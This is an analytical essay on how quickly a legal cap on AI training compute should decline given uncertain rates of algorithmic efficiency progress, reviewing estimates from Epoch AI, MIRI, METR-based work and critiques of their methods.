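# How fast should a training-compute cap fall when the pace of algorithmic progress is uncertain?

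## What a falling compute cap is meant to do

A training-compute cap is a legal maximum on the computation used to train a single artificial-intelligence model. Advocates propose an international cap, binding on companies and governments, to keep models below a level of capability that the advocates consider too dangerous. No government has enacted one. The compute thresholds in existing laws are milder. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) explains that the European Union's AI Act requires developers who train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ operations to notify the European Commission, test the model and secure it, but still allows them to build it.

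Developers keep finding ways to get more capability out of the same computation, so a fixed cap becomes more permissive every year. Its advocates want it to fall for this reason. How fast it should fall depends on how fast training methods improve, which researchers have measured only roughly. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate, that the computation needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. Later estimates are mostly faster but vary widely.

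### What the cap counts

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting a set of numbers, its parameters, to improve its predictions on a large body of data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that chips use for decimals. Chip speed, by contrast, is measured in FLOP per second. Heim and Koessler calculate that one NVIDIA A100, a data-centre processor rated at 312 trillion FLOP per second, performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. A developer would therefore exceed a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP by running more than about 5,300 of these chips at full speed for a week, or 530 for ten weeks. Ho and colleagues estimate a language model's training compute as roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens (word fragments) in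 the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters would therefore reach 10²⁴ FLOP after about 1.7 trillion tokens.

Regulators are interested in compute because it is a proxy for capability. Researchers have found that a model's error falls predictably as training compute grows, a pattern known as scaling laws, and lower error tends to bring broader abilities. A developer can calculate a run's compute before training starts, and the company that rents out the chips can check it without learning the developer's secrets. But Heim and Koessler regard compute as a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk, and they recommend it only as a first filter, followed by tests of the model. A cap relies more on the proxy than a filter does, because no later test corrects the mistake when a small model turns out to be dangerous or a large one harmless.

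There is also some dispute about which operations to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long first run on general data. They argue that the scaling laws describe that stage and that the fine-tuning that follows usually adds about 1% to the total. That was a fair description in 2024, but developers of reasoning models now rely much more on training after the first run. A cap that ignored this later training would give them a reason to shift effort into it, so it makes sense for a cap to count every operation used to train the model.

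### Why a fixed cap loosens

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) models performance as p = f(b), where b is the compute budget and f represents the current state of training methods. Research improves f, so the same budget gives higher performance each year. Reaching a given performance therefore takes less compute each year, which lets more developers reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A developer whose budget never changes also gets a better model each year, which they call the performance effect. A fixed cap limits b but not f, so the best model that anyone may lawfully train keeps improving.

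Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by Anson Ho, compares two OpenAI models that used about the same amount of training compute, GPT-3 from 2020 and gpt-oss-20b from 2025. The newer model does substantially better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Ho calculates an improvement of 2× to 5× a year from this comparison. If governments had frozen a cap at GPT-3's compute in 2020, gpt-oss-20b would have been legal under it five years later.

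The example relies on one benchmark, which is a narrow measure, and better algorithms account for only part of the improvement. Ho thinks that much of the progress comes from better data, including text generated by larger models. Training a small model on a larger one's output, known as distillation, cuts the compute needed to match what the larger model can already do, but it does not produce capabilities that no model has reached. Researchers therefore distinguish progress at the frontier from the catch-up rate, which is how fast the compute needed to match an existing capability falls when earlier models are available to learn from. Some of the catch-up gains would not occur under a cap that had forbidden the larger models.

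Cheaper chips do not loosen a cap measured in FLOP. Heim and Koessler point out that a fall in the price of computation changes who can afford a training run of a given size, but not the model it produces. The schedule for lowering the cap therefore has to follow only progress in algorithms and data.

A falling compute cap is meant to hold effective compute constant, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. If methods have become four times as efficient since that date, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP has an effective compute of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because the older methods would have needed that much to produce the same model. The law can limit training compute directly, but danger depends more closely on effective compute. If the cap falls exactly as fast as efficiency improves, the largest permitted effective compute stays constant, and the strongest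 permitted model stays about as capable. Heim and Koessler treat that pace as an upper limit on how quickly a threshold needs to fall, because society may get better at defending itself, and a model of fixed capability may then pose less risk. Whether to count on better defences is a separate judgement from how fast algorithms improve.

### Where the idea comes from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made an early and prominent call for a falling cap in TIME on 29 March 2023. His article, *The Open Letter on AI Doesn't Go Far Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023), responded to a public letter asking for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which he thought far too short. He called for a ceiling on the computing power that anyone may use to train a system, which governments should "move … downward over the coming years to compensate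 for more efficient training algorithms", with no exceptions for themselves or their militaries (extracted in the forum post *Pausing AI developments isn't enough*).

Later that year, Miotti and Akash Wasil turned the idea into a draft treaty, presented in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023). Article II bans systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and obliges states to regulate those between 10²¹ and 10²⁴. Under Article III, the parties meet at least once a year to review the ban's threshold, and they acknowledge that dangerous systems will need less compute over time because of better algorithms and other advances, such as new prompting techniques. Miotti expects the thresholds to fall. However, an international agency may lift the ban if there is compelling evidence that the agency can build human-level AI safely.

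*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the drafts in circulation and found that the level at which regulation would begin ranges from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. It also found wide agreement that these thresholds would need periodic revision because of algorithmic efficiency. MIRI's Technical Governance Team has its own thresholds. Neither the TIME article nor the draft treaty specifies how fast thresholds should be revised, so a yearly meeting could lower one by any amount or not at all.

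Heim and Koessler distinguish fixed thresholds that regulators revise from thresholds that move by rule. American and European lawmakers chose fixed thresholds. The moving thresholds that Heim and Koessler mention track the largest existing model, so they would rise as developers spent more. A cap meant to keep capability constant has to fall as training becomes more efficient, so it needs a rate of decline.

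### Halving times and yearly factors

Researchers state the speed of progress in several units. The halving time, H, is the number of months in which the training compute needed for a fixed capability falls by half. The efficiency rate, a, is the factor by which it falls in a year, so that 3× a year means that a third of the compute suffices twelve months later. A year contains 12/H halvings, which gives

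a = 2^(12/H)

and, after taking logarithms and rearranging,

H = 12 × ln 2 / ln a ≈ 8.32 / ln a.

A halving time of 8 months means 1.5 halvings a year, which is a factor of 2^1.5, or 2.8×, a year. The halving time in months equals 12 ln 2, or 8.32, divided by the natural logarithm of the annual factor. This gives 7.6 months for 3× a year, 3.6 months for 10× and 2.1 months for 50×.

| Halving time (months) | Efficiency rate (a year) | Orders of magnitude a year | A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP one year later, if it keeps pace |
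|---|---|---|---|
| 8.0 | 2.8× | 0.45 | 3.5 × 10²³ |
| 7.6 | 3× | 0.48 | 3.3 × 10²³ |
| 5.0 | 5.3× | 0.72 | 1.9 × 10²³ |
| 3.6 | 10× | 1.00 | 1.0 × 10²³ |
| 2.1 | 50× | 1.70 | 2.0 × 10²² |

Published conversions agree with the formula, apart from rounding. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, equates progress of 4× a year with a halving time of 6 months, and 3× a year with 7.5 months. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* equates its headline rate of 60× with a halving time of 2 months, and a rate of 16× with 2.9 months, where the formula gives 3.0.

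MIRI also states the 60× figure as 1.76 orders of magnitude a year. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and the number of them is the base-10 logarithm of the yearly factor. This is the right scale for comparing and averaging rates, because efficiency gains multiply. The ordinary average of 2× and 200× is 101×, which is close to the higher figure and fifty times the lower one. On the logarithmic scale the midpoint is 20×, a factor of ten from each. (MIRI's forecast for the coming year happens to have just this shape: 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.)

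Halving times can be misleading when they are short. Shortening the halving time from 8 months to 7 raises the yearly factor from 2.8× to 3.3×, which hardly matters, but shortening it from 3 months to 2 raises the factor from 16× to 64×.

### How far a wrong rate lets the cap drift

A cap that falls at a steady pace has a halving time too. Call it h, and let the cap start at C₀. After T months the cap stands at C₀ × 2^(−T/h). Meanwhile training methods have become 2^(T/H) times as efficient, where H is the true halving time. The largest effective compute that the law permits is the product of the two, so relative to the start it has changed by a factor of

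2^(T/H) × 2^(−T/h) = 2^(T(1/H − 1/h)).

This factor is the drift. If the two halving times are equal, its exponent is zero and permitted effective compute stays constant. It grows if methods improve faster than the schedule assumes and shrinks if they improve more slowly.

Suppose the drafters set the cap to halve every h = 8 months, but algorithmic progress actually halves the compute needed for a given result every H = 5 months. After one year, the cap has fallen by a factor of 2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8, from 10²⁴ to 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP, while methods have become 2^(12/5) ≈ 5.3 times as efficient. The largest legal run is then equivalent to 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the original methods, or 1.9 times the starting cap. This growth compounds to 3.5× after two years and 6.5× after three. Under a fixed cap, effective compute would have grown 5.3× in the first year, so even a schedule that is too slow removes much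 of the growth. If the true halving time is instead 12 months, the cap falls too fast, and after a year it allows only 0.71 times the effective compute it allowed at the start.

The formula depends on the difference between 1/H and 1/h, so errors of the same number of months can have very different effects. With a three-month error, the effective compute allowed under the cap grows 1.9× in a year if a planner assumes a halving time of 8 months and the truth is 5, but 12× if the planner assumes 5 and the truth is 2.

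The formula also treats H as a constant. If the pace varies, the rates have to be averaged, not the halving times. Six months at a halving time of 4 months and six at 12 make two halvings in the year, the same as a steady halving time of 6 months, whereas averaging 4 and 12 gives 8. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) raises two harder problems. Its experiments suggest that progress comes in jumps, with long stretches of small refinements between rare changes of architecture, so a schedule might look too strict for years and then suddenly be too loose. They also suggest that the gain depends on the size of the run. By Ho's account of these experiments, a modern Transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older type of network at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If that pattern holds at the scales a treaty would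 govern, new methods would help less as the cap falls to smaller runs, and the formula would overstate the drift. The experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, a million times below the draft treaty's ban, so they are a reason for caution about the formula but not a basis for correcting it.

### Choosing h without knowing H

The planner has to write h into the schedule before anyone knows H, so the cap may fall too slowly or too fast. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) describes both risks: developers might build artificial general intelligence outside international control, or the rule might delay safe AI development. (The paper attaches "too low" to the first risk and "too high" to the second, which is backwards for a threshold that bans whatever lies above it.) A cap that falls too slowly uses up its headroom, the factor between the starting cap and the compute at which a model becomes dangerous.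 A cap that falls too fast bans models no more capable than those it allowed on its first day, and does so again every year until someone corrects it.

If the two errors were equally harmful, a planner could set h equal to a central estimate of H. But people who want a cap mostly believe that a cap that is too loose is worse than one that is too strict, because a review conference can loosen a strict rule but cannot undo a catastrophe. Statisticians call this an asymmetric loss. It justifies a safety margin, meaning a schedule stricter than the central estimate requires, with a lower starting level, a faster decline or both. The size of the margin should depend on how much worse a loose cap is, how wide the range of plausible halving times is, and how long a wrong rate would run before anyone could change it. Under the draft treaty, the parties meet at least once a year, so they would never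 wait more than about twelve months for a chance to correct a wrong rate.

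## How the eight-month estimate was made

The eight-month halving time comes from a statistical fit to published results, not from new training experiments. Ho and colleagues, most of them at Epoch AI, collected the scores of a few hundred language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted an equation that links a model's score to its size, its training data and its publication date. They credited better algorithms with any improvement that size and data could not explain.

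### Scoring models by perplexity

Comparing a network from 2013 with one from 2023 requires a benchmark with published scores for both, and few have been in use that long. Ho and colleagues used the text datasets WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, both drawn from Wikipedia, and the older Penn Treebank.

The score is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token. At each point in the test text, the model gives a probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss, L, is the average of −ln(probability) over all the tokens, and perplexity is e^L. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1 in 20 has a loss of ln 20, or about 3.0, and a perplexity of 20, as if it were picking at random from 20 equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1. A year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by around 10%, by the paper's estimate.

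The team found more than 400 scored models, most of them in about 200 papers, and evaluated 25 themselves. About 231 had all the inputs for the equation: a score, a date, the number of parameters and the training data size. For the main analysis, the team kept at most three models from any one paper, which removed about 50 more. They also excluded models trained by distillation, reasoning that these scale differently. Excluding distilled models matters for a cap because it brings the estimate closer to the rate of progress at the frontier than to the catch-up rate.

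### Adding the date to a scaling law

The equation starts from a scaling law that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The term with N is the error from having too small a model, and the term with D is the error from having too little data. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Ho and colleagues mostly set E to zero because they could not estimate it reliably from their data, and including it changed the halving time only slightly, to 8.8 months.

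They then replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow with the calendar:

N_eff = N × e^(g_N × years), D_eff = D × e^(g_D × years).

In this equation, a model trained on a billion tokens in 2020 behaves like an older model trained on several billion. The growth rates g_N and g_D represent algorithmic progress. The estimate of g_D is the rate at which the data error shrinks each year divided by the rate at which it shrinks as data increases. In the first version of the paper, the yearly coefficient is 0.036 and the exponent on data is 0.040, so g_D is 0.036/0.040 = 0.9. Waiting a year therefore helps as much as multiplying the training data by e^0.9, or 2.46. For parameters, the coefficients are 0.004 and 0.068, which gives a factor of only 1.06.

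Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two factors multiply. Together they make 2.6× a year, and the conversion formula gives a halving time of 8.32 / ln 2.6, or about 8.7 months. The paper reaches the same place by combining halving times:

1/H = 1/H_N + 1/H_D.

Here H_N is about 141 months and H_D about 9.2 months, which again gives 8.7 months. The reported figure is 8.4 months because it is the median of 100 fits, each to a random resample of the data (bootstrapping).

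The split between data and parameters is much less reliable than the total. Neither yearly coefficient is statistically distinguishable from zero on its own. When one is high in a resample, the other is low, so their combined effect stays fairly steady. Even so, the total depends on dividing by a very small number. With the yearly coefficient held at 0.036, the yearly gain in data efficiency falls from 4.8× to 1.8× as the exponent on data rises from 0.023 to 0.062, the ends of its 95% interval.

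### Choosing among ninety specifications

Many other equations would have been reasonable. Progress might affect only parameters or only data, or differ between benchmarks, and transformers might follow a different exponent from earlier recurrent networks. Ho and colleagues fitted 15 such equations, each with six strengths of regularisation (a penalty that discourages large coefficients), for a total of 90 specifications.

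The researchers compared the specifications by leave-one-out cross-validation, which means fitting the equation to every language model except one, predicting the missing score, and repeating this for each model. Their preferred specification has an average squared error of 0.0486. One other had a slightly lower error, 0.0485, but it needed two more coefficients and produced a separate rate of progress for each benchmark. Specifications with no algorithmic progress did clearly worse, with errors of 0.063 or more. The scores are therefore good evidence that algorithms improved, but much weaker evidence of how fast, since specifications that predict about equally well give quite different rates.

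The preferred specification gives 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3. That interval covers sampling noise, the variation from having this collection of models rather than another, but takes the chosen equation as given. When the team pooled the ten specifications that did best in cross-validation, the median was similar, at 7.8 months, but the interval widened to 1.5 to 17.6.

The estimate also depends on smaller choices, such as how to define D. The main analysis defines it as the size of the training set. Some developers train on the same text several times, so D could instead count every token the model processes, including repeats. Under that definition, the median falls to 3.5 months if the team drops models whose number of passes is unknown, and rises to 9.1 months if they assume a single pass for those models. Ho and colleagues call the results broadly consistent, which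 is fair given how much the intervals overlap. But a planner who had only the medians would lower a cap by a factor of 11 a year in one case and 2.5 in the other.

### The published version and the corrected interval

The version that Ho and colleagues published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, has different numbers. The preferred specification gives 6.1 months. Pooling across the model structures gives 7.5 months, with an interval of 1.7 to 22.5, which the abstract rounds to "approximately every 8 months" and "around 2 to 22 months". Ho and colleagues describe the pooled interval as 90% in some places and 95% in another, and they note in a footnote that there is reason to be sceptical of its fast end.

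Anson Ho reports in a 2026 essay for Epoch AI that Parker Whitfill found a bug in the paper's code, which did not change the numbers much. Ho keeps the central estimate at 3× a year but gives a 95% interval of 1.5× to 64×, calculated on updated data. That interval corresponds to halving times of about 20 months to 2 months.

| Estimate | Halving time (months) | Interval (months) | Efficiency rate (a year) |
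|---|---|---|---|
| First version, preferred specification | 8.4 | 4.5–14.3 | 2.7× (1.8×–6.3×) |
| First version, ten best pooled | 7.8 | 1.5–17.6 | 2.9× (1.6×–256×) |
| Published version, preferred specification | 6.1 | 3.3–11.3 (90%) | 3.9× (2.1×–12×) |
| Published version, structures pooled | 7.5 | 1.7–22.5 | 3.0× (1.4×–133×) |
| Ho's 2026 summary | 7.6 | 2–20 | 3× (1.5×–64×) |

The gap between 133× and 64× at the fast end is not very meaningful, because short halving times magnify small differences. The slow end varies less, ranging from 1.4× to 1.8× in every row except one.

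### What the intervals leave out

All of these intervals describe pre-training. Ho and colleagues deliberately excluded later improvements, such as better fine-tuning or prompting a model to write out its reasoning. These can make a model much better at mathematics or programming without making it any better at predicting Wikipedia. A cap that counts all training compute would loosen as post-training improved, and the eight-month figure doesn't account for that. Ho thinks there is too little public data on post-training compute to estimate a trend, though his guess for all training, including post-training, is around 10× a year.

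The benchmark is also a long way from what a cap is supposed to control. Regulators care how well a model predicts encyclopaedia articles only as a sign of broader ability, and perplexity can be a misleading sign. In one experiment that the paper cites, including Wikipedia and other high-quality text in a training set, without changing its size, cut a model's WikiText perplexity from 8.27 to 5.59. That equals nearly four years of progress at 10% a year. Ho and colleagues expect this to distort only a few of their models. To check whether differences in how models divide text into tokens affected the estimate, they added a term for vocabulary size and got a halving time of 8.0 months. They also calculate that feeding models longer passages could account for loss reductions 10% to 60% as large as those they attribute to algorithms. Whether longer passages count as algorithmic progress is partly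 a matter of definition.

The sample contains few very large runs. Of the models with known training compute, about 80% used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP. The top of that range is a hundredth of the 10²⁴ FLOP at which the draft treaty's ban begins. No single comparison in the data shows the whole trend, either. Eight or nine years at the estimated pace would multiply efficiency by about 22,000, but according to the paper, the sample contains no gain of even 10,000 times.

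Finally, the equation assumes that efficiency depends only on the date and grows at a constant rate. The transformer fits this assumption poorly, since it arrived in 2017 and was worth about 9.6× in compute by the published estimate, or roughly two years of average progress in one step. To look for a change of pace, the team let the rate differ before and after a cut-off year, and tried each year from 2016 to 2020. Estimated progress was faster after every cut-off, but the difference was large only for 2017. They concluded that there was no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, and that their test was too weak to rule out a modest one. The data end in 2023, so they can't show any later change in pace.

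### Easy and hard thresholds

A simpler way to measure progress is to pick a level of performance and see how much compute developers needed to reach it in successive years. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown did this for image classification in 2020, using the accuracy of AlexNet, the best system of 2012, as their threshold. They found that the compute needed to match it had fallen 44-fold, halving every 16 months.

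Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, showed how much this method depends on the threshold. Both later worked on the language-model study. They estimated halving times for five levels of accuracy on ImageNet, the standard test of image classification:

| Accuracy threshold | Halving time (months) | Efficiency rate (a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 | 2.9× |
| 70% | 7.46 | 3.0× |
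| 80% | 6.71 | 3.5× |
| 84% | 5.35 | 4.7× |
| 88% | 0.67 | about 250,000× |

AlexNet scored about 63%, and the best models at the time of the study scored about 87% without extra training data. Old methods can reach an easy threshold with more compute, so newer methods appear to save only a moderate amount. A hard threshold may be out of reach for old methods at any realistic scale. The compute they would have needed is then enormous or undefined, and almost all of the achievement counts as algorithmic progress. The last row implies that image classifiers became 250,000 times as efficient in a year, which is implausible and shows that the method breaks down near the frontier. Erdil and Besiroglu's own estimate used an equation fitted to 124 models instead of a threshold, and gave a halving time of about 9 months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months.

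A cap is meant to prevent capabilities at or beyond the frontier, where threshold estimates show the fastest progress and are least trustworthy. Ho and colleagues avoid choosing a threshold by fitting one equation to all their models, but the equation imposes the same rate of progress at every level of performance. When they tried the threshold method as a check, they got halving times of 14.9 months for matching Megatron-LM, 5.9 for GPT-2 and 6.9 for Gopher, which are language models of different strengths. The spread is much smaller than in the vision study, but it still runs from 1.7× to 4.1× a year.

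Measured progress also depends on the starting point. *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a summary that the research group MIT FutureTech posted of its own scaling experiments, explains that the same series of models can show exponential progress against one older algorithm and none against another.

### Whitfill's objection

A more basic criticism is that the estimate assumes every laboratory has equally good methods on a given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that the quality of methods differs between laboratories, and that laboratories probably choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how good their methods are.

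Suppose that laboratories with better methods use less training data because they can release leading models without huge training sets. Models trained on less data will then do better than their size and date would predict. A statistician who cannot see the difference in methods will underestimate how much extra data helps, so the estimated exponent β will be too small. Because the rate of progress is the yearly coefficient divided by β, the estimated rate will be too high. If the laboratories with the best methods instead have the largest training sets, β will be too large and the estimated rate too low.

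Whitfill gives one piece of evidence that the estimate is too fast. Experiments that vary the data while holding the algorithm fixed put β at about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues get 0.04. Dividing by 0.37 instead of 0.04 cuts the estimated growth rate to about a ninth, which lengthens the halving time from 8.4 months to about 76, or more than six years, and lowers the efficiency rate to 1.1× a year. If so, a cap that halved every eight months would be far too strict. Ho, writing about his own paper, called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal."

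The full factor of nine is hard to believe, though, and Whitfill himself calls it a first-pass argument. Ho and colleagues had already noticed the gap between the exponents. They suggest that most of their models fall in a range of compute where curves with either exponent look much alike. Whitfill's own algebra also gives a reason for doubt. In his simplified version of the equation, which keeps only the data term, selection bias can shift credit between data and algorithms but cannot change the total improvement per year. If ln D grows by g a year, then

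0.036 + 0.04g = true yearly coefficient + 0.37g.

The true coefficient is therefore 0.036 − 0.33g, which is positive only if g is below 0.11, meaning that training sets grew by less than about 12% a year. They grew far faster than that between 2012 and 2023, so an exponent of 0.37 would mean that algorithms got worse over the decade. This makes it unlikely that selection bias explains the whole gap.

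Even a much smaller bias would matter. If the true exponent were 0.05 and training sets grew 2.7× a year (g = 1), the same equation would give a true coefficient of 0.026 and a growth rate of 0.026/0.05 = 0.52. The halving time for data efficiency would then be 16 months, compared with 9 months under the original coefficients.

Whitfill's simulations suggest errors of about this size. He took the actual dates and dataset sizes from the study, set the true growth rate at 45% a year (a halving time of about 18 months), and varied the correlation between a laboratory's hidden quality and its use of data. With a correlation of −0.5, the standard method gave a growth rate of 93% a year, or a halving time of 9 months. With a correlation of +0.5, it gave 16.5%, or a halving time of just over four years. He warns that the size of the errors depends on how much he assumed laboratories differ.

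Nobody knows the sign of the real correlation, so a planner cannot tell whether to correct the eight-month figure up or down. More data of the same kind would not help, because the bias does not shrink as the sample grows. Whitfill recommends running experiments in which researchers set the compute and the algorithm themselves, or studying a natural event that changed how much compute laboratories used without changing how good their methods were.

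## What estimates from 2025 and 2026 add

Researchers have since made estimates using newer models and broader tests than text prediction, and most imply faster progress than the eight-month halving time. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that efficiency improves about 6× a year. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) got 3.5× in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Aaron Scher of MIRI measured 16× to 60× in December 2025, and Anson Ho's best guess in his 2026 essay for Epoch AI is 10×.

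| Estimate | Method | Data | Efficiency rate (a year) | Range (a year) | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Put models on one capability scale, then separate compute from better methods | 179 models and 38 benchmarks; 12 Llama models fix the key parameter | 6× | 2×–50× | 4.6 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Growth in the length of task that models can do, minus the part due to compute | METR's task measurements; Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 for the effect of compute | 3.5× | 2×–37× | 6.6 |
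| Scher for MIRI, measured | Fall in the least compute that reaches a given score | Models from 2023 to 2025, scored on an index of ten benchmarks | 16× (median), 57× (weighted mean) | 2×–30,000× | 3.0, 2.1 |
| Scher for MIRI, own view | Judgement | The measurement above and earlier studies | 20× | 2×–200× | 2.8 |
| Ho for Epoch AI, 2026 | Judgement, for all training | Published estimates and case studies | 10× | 2×–50× | 3.6 |

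The ranges are of different kinds. The first spans the results from three model families, and the second is a 95% confidence interval. The third runs from the slowest to the fastest of Scher's trend lines. The last two are one person's subjective 80% intervals.

### A common scale for capability

Models soon score close to 100% on any one benchmark, which makes it hard to track progress for more than a year or two. In 2025, Ho and colleagues combined 1,324 scores from many benchmarks into one scale. Each model gets a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D. The predicted score rises along an S-shaped curve as C − D grows, and is 50% when C equals D.

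They then related capability to training compute, F:

C = k ln F + b.

Here k measures how much capability rises with extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

Estimating k is difficult because larger models also tend to be newer and to use better methods. To keep the methods constant, the team looked for model families that a developer had trained at several sizes with one recipe. Only three had enough data: Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. They gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models of their day, excluding distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 5.9, or roughly 6× a year.

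The values of k from Llama and Llama 2 imply rates of 5× and 4× a year, while the much lower k from Llama 3.1 implies 20×. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to drop it. Other ways of estimating k widen the range. Estimating it from all models at once gives 2.7× a year, which is probably too low because that method attributes some of the gains from newer algorithms to compute. A plain regression on compute and release date gives 20×, but compute and date rise together, so the regression cannot separate their effects well. As with the eight-month estimate, the result depends on dividing by a small number estimated from little data.

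### Working back from the length of tasks

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon: the length of software task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025 this doubled about every seven months. Whitfill and colleagues attribute the growth to compute and better methods together:

growth in horizon = γ × (growth in training compute + growth in efficiency).

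All three growth rates are in natural-log units per year. The factor γ is an elasticity, so a 1% rise in compute lengthens the horizon by γ%. The team estimated γ at 0.454 from Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which come in sizes spanning about four orders of magnitude of compute. Ten times the compute therefore makes the tasks a model can do 10^0.454, or 2.8, times as long, and twice the compute makes them 1.4 times as long.

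Rearranging the equation gives the efficiency rate:

growth in efficiency = (growth in horizon) / γ − growth in training compute.

A seven-month doubling is a growth rate of 1.19 a year. The training compute of notable models has grown about 4.1× a year, a rate of 1.41. Dividing 1.19 by 0.454 and subtracting 1.41 gives 1.21, or about 3.3× a year. Whitfill and colleagues matched compute estimates to the models that METR had tested and got 1.265, or 3.5×. Ho's later summary rounds this to 3×.

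This estimate includes post-training, since better post-training also lengthens the horizon, and it measures useful work instead of text prediction. But it is very sensitive to the trend in horizons. Ho and colleagues mention that METR saw signs in 2024 of the doubling time shortening from seven months to four. Changing only the doubling time to four months raises the estimate to 24× a year. Reasoning models probably account for much of that speed-up, and an elasticity estimated from Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 may not fit them. So 24× is a poor estimate, but it shows that a cap based on the 3.5× figure would offer little protection if the recent trend continues.

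### The cheapest model at each score

Scher's method is the most direct. He set thresholds at every fifth point from 5 to 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each threshold he found the first model to reach it, then each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. A line through those models shows how fast the compute requirement fell.

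The median across thresholds is 16× a year. When Scher weighted the thresholds by how much he trusted each, the mean was 57×, which he rounds to 60×. As a check, he compared two Alibaba models. Training Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later, scored higher and took 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is 11 times less compute, or 47× a year if the pace held.

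Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind and a co-author of the 2025 Rosetta Stone paper, objected in the comments. He first argued that two models were responsible for the result, Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3. He said their developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could match them with much less compute even if the field had made little progress. In reply, Scher removed both models. The median stayed at 16× and the weighted mean fell only to 44×. Shah accepted that his claim was wrong, though he thought the fall in the mean was large for one or two data points.

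Shah was right to distrust the mean, though for a slightly different reason. The slope at one threshold, 45 points, is 30,000× a year, estimated from six models released within seven months. Without that threshold, and with Scher's other weights unchanged, the weighted mean drops from 57× to 25×. Leaving out the next steepest threshold, 25 points, as well lowers it to 17×, close to the median of 16×. The median is therefore the better summary of Scher's data, and the 60× in his title comes mostly from two of the twelve thresholds.

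Shah also objected that the index may overstate the ability of newer models, because developers increasingly tune their models to do well on popular benchmarks and test questions leak into training data. Scher agreed that these were important limitations. They make his rate too fast by an unknown amount, although a benchmark can also miss real gains.

Scher and Shah disagreed more about reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Scher tested them at their highest effort setting. In his Qwen comparison, the newer model used about 60 million tokens to complete the index, and the older one used 8.5 million. Shah thought this shifted compute from training to answering, which makes training look more efficient than it is. Scher saw reasoning as ordinary algorithmic progress, like the arrival of the transformer. He added that answering costs little compared with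 the harm a dangerous model could do, and cited a study in which AI-written cyber exploits cost about $24 each. Shah thought costs still mattered for the hardest tasks models can do today.

Scher's argument is the stronger one for a cap on training compute. If a small model becomes dangerous when given more compute at inference, the cap has failed, whoever pays for that compute. High running costs would limit how many people could use such a model, which matters for some risks but not others.

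Scher's compute figures also mostly leave out post-training. He expects post-training to add less than 10% for the great majority of models in his data, but names Grok 4 as an exception. Under a cap that counts all training, newer models would have higher compute totals than in his data, so the measured fall in compute would be slower.

### The forecasts for 29 September 2026

Scher used his view to make a testable forecast. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the index with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. He predicted that a year later the least compute used to train any model scoring 65 would be about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a fall of 20×. Shah, taking Scher's data at face value, predicted 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a fall of 13×.

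| Forecaster | Central forecast (FLOP) | 80% interval (FLOP) | Fall in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10²³ | 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 20× (2×–200×) |
| Shah | 3 × 10²³ | 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴ | 13× (4×–63×) |

The date has passed, but neither forecast seems to have a published result. Settling them requires a credible compute estimate for the best-scoring small model and its score on the index as it stood in December 2025, because Artificial Analysis changes the benchmarks in its average over time. Scher expected the index to change, and Shah assumed in his forecast that it would behave regularly.

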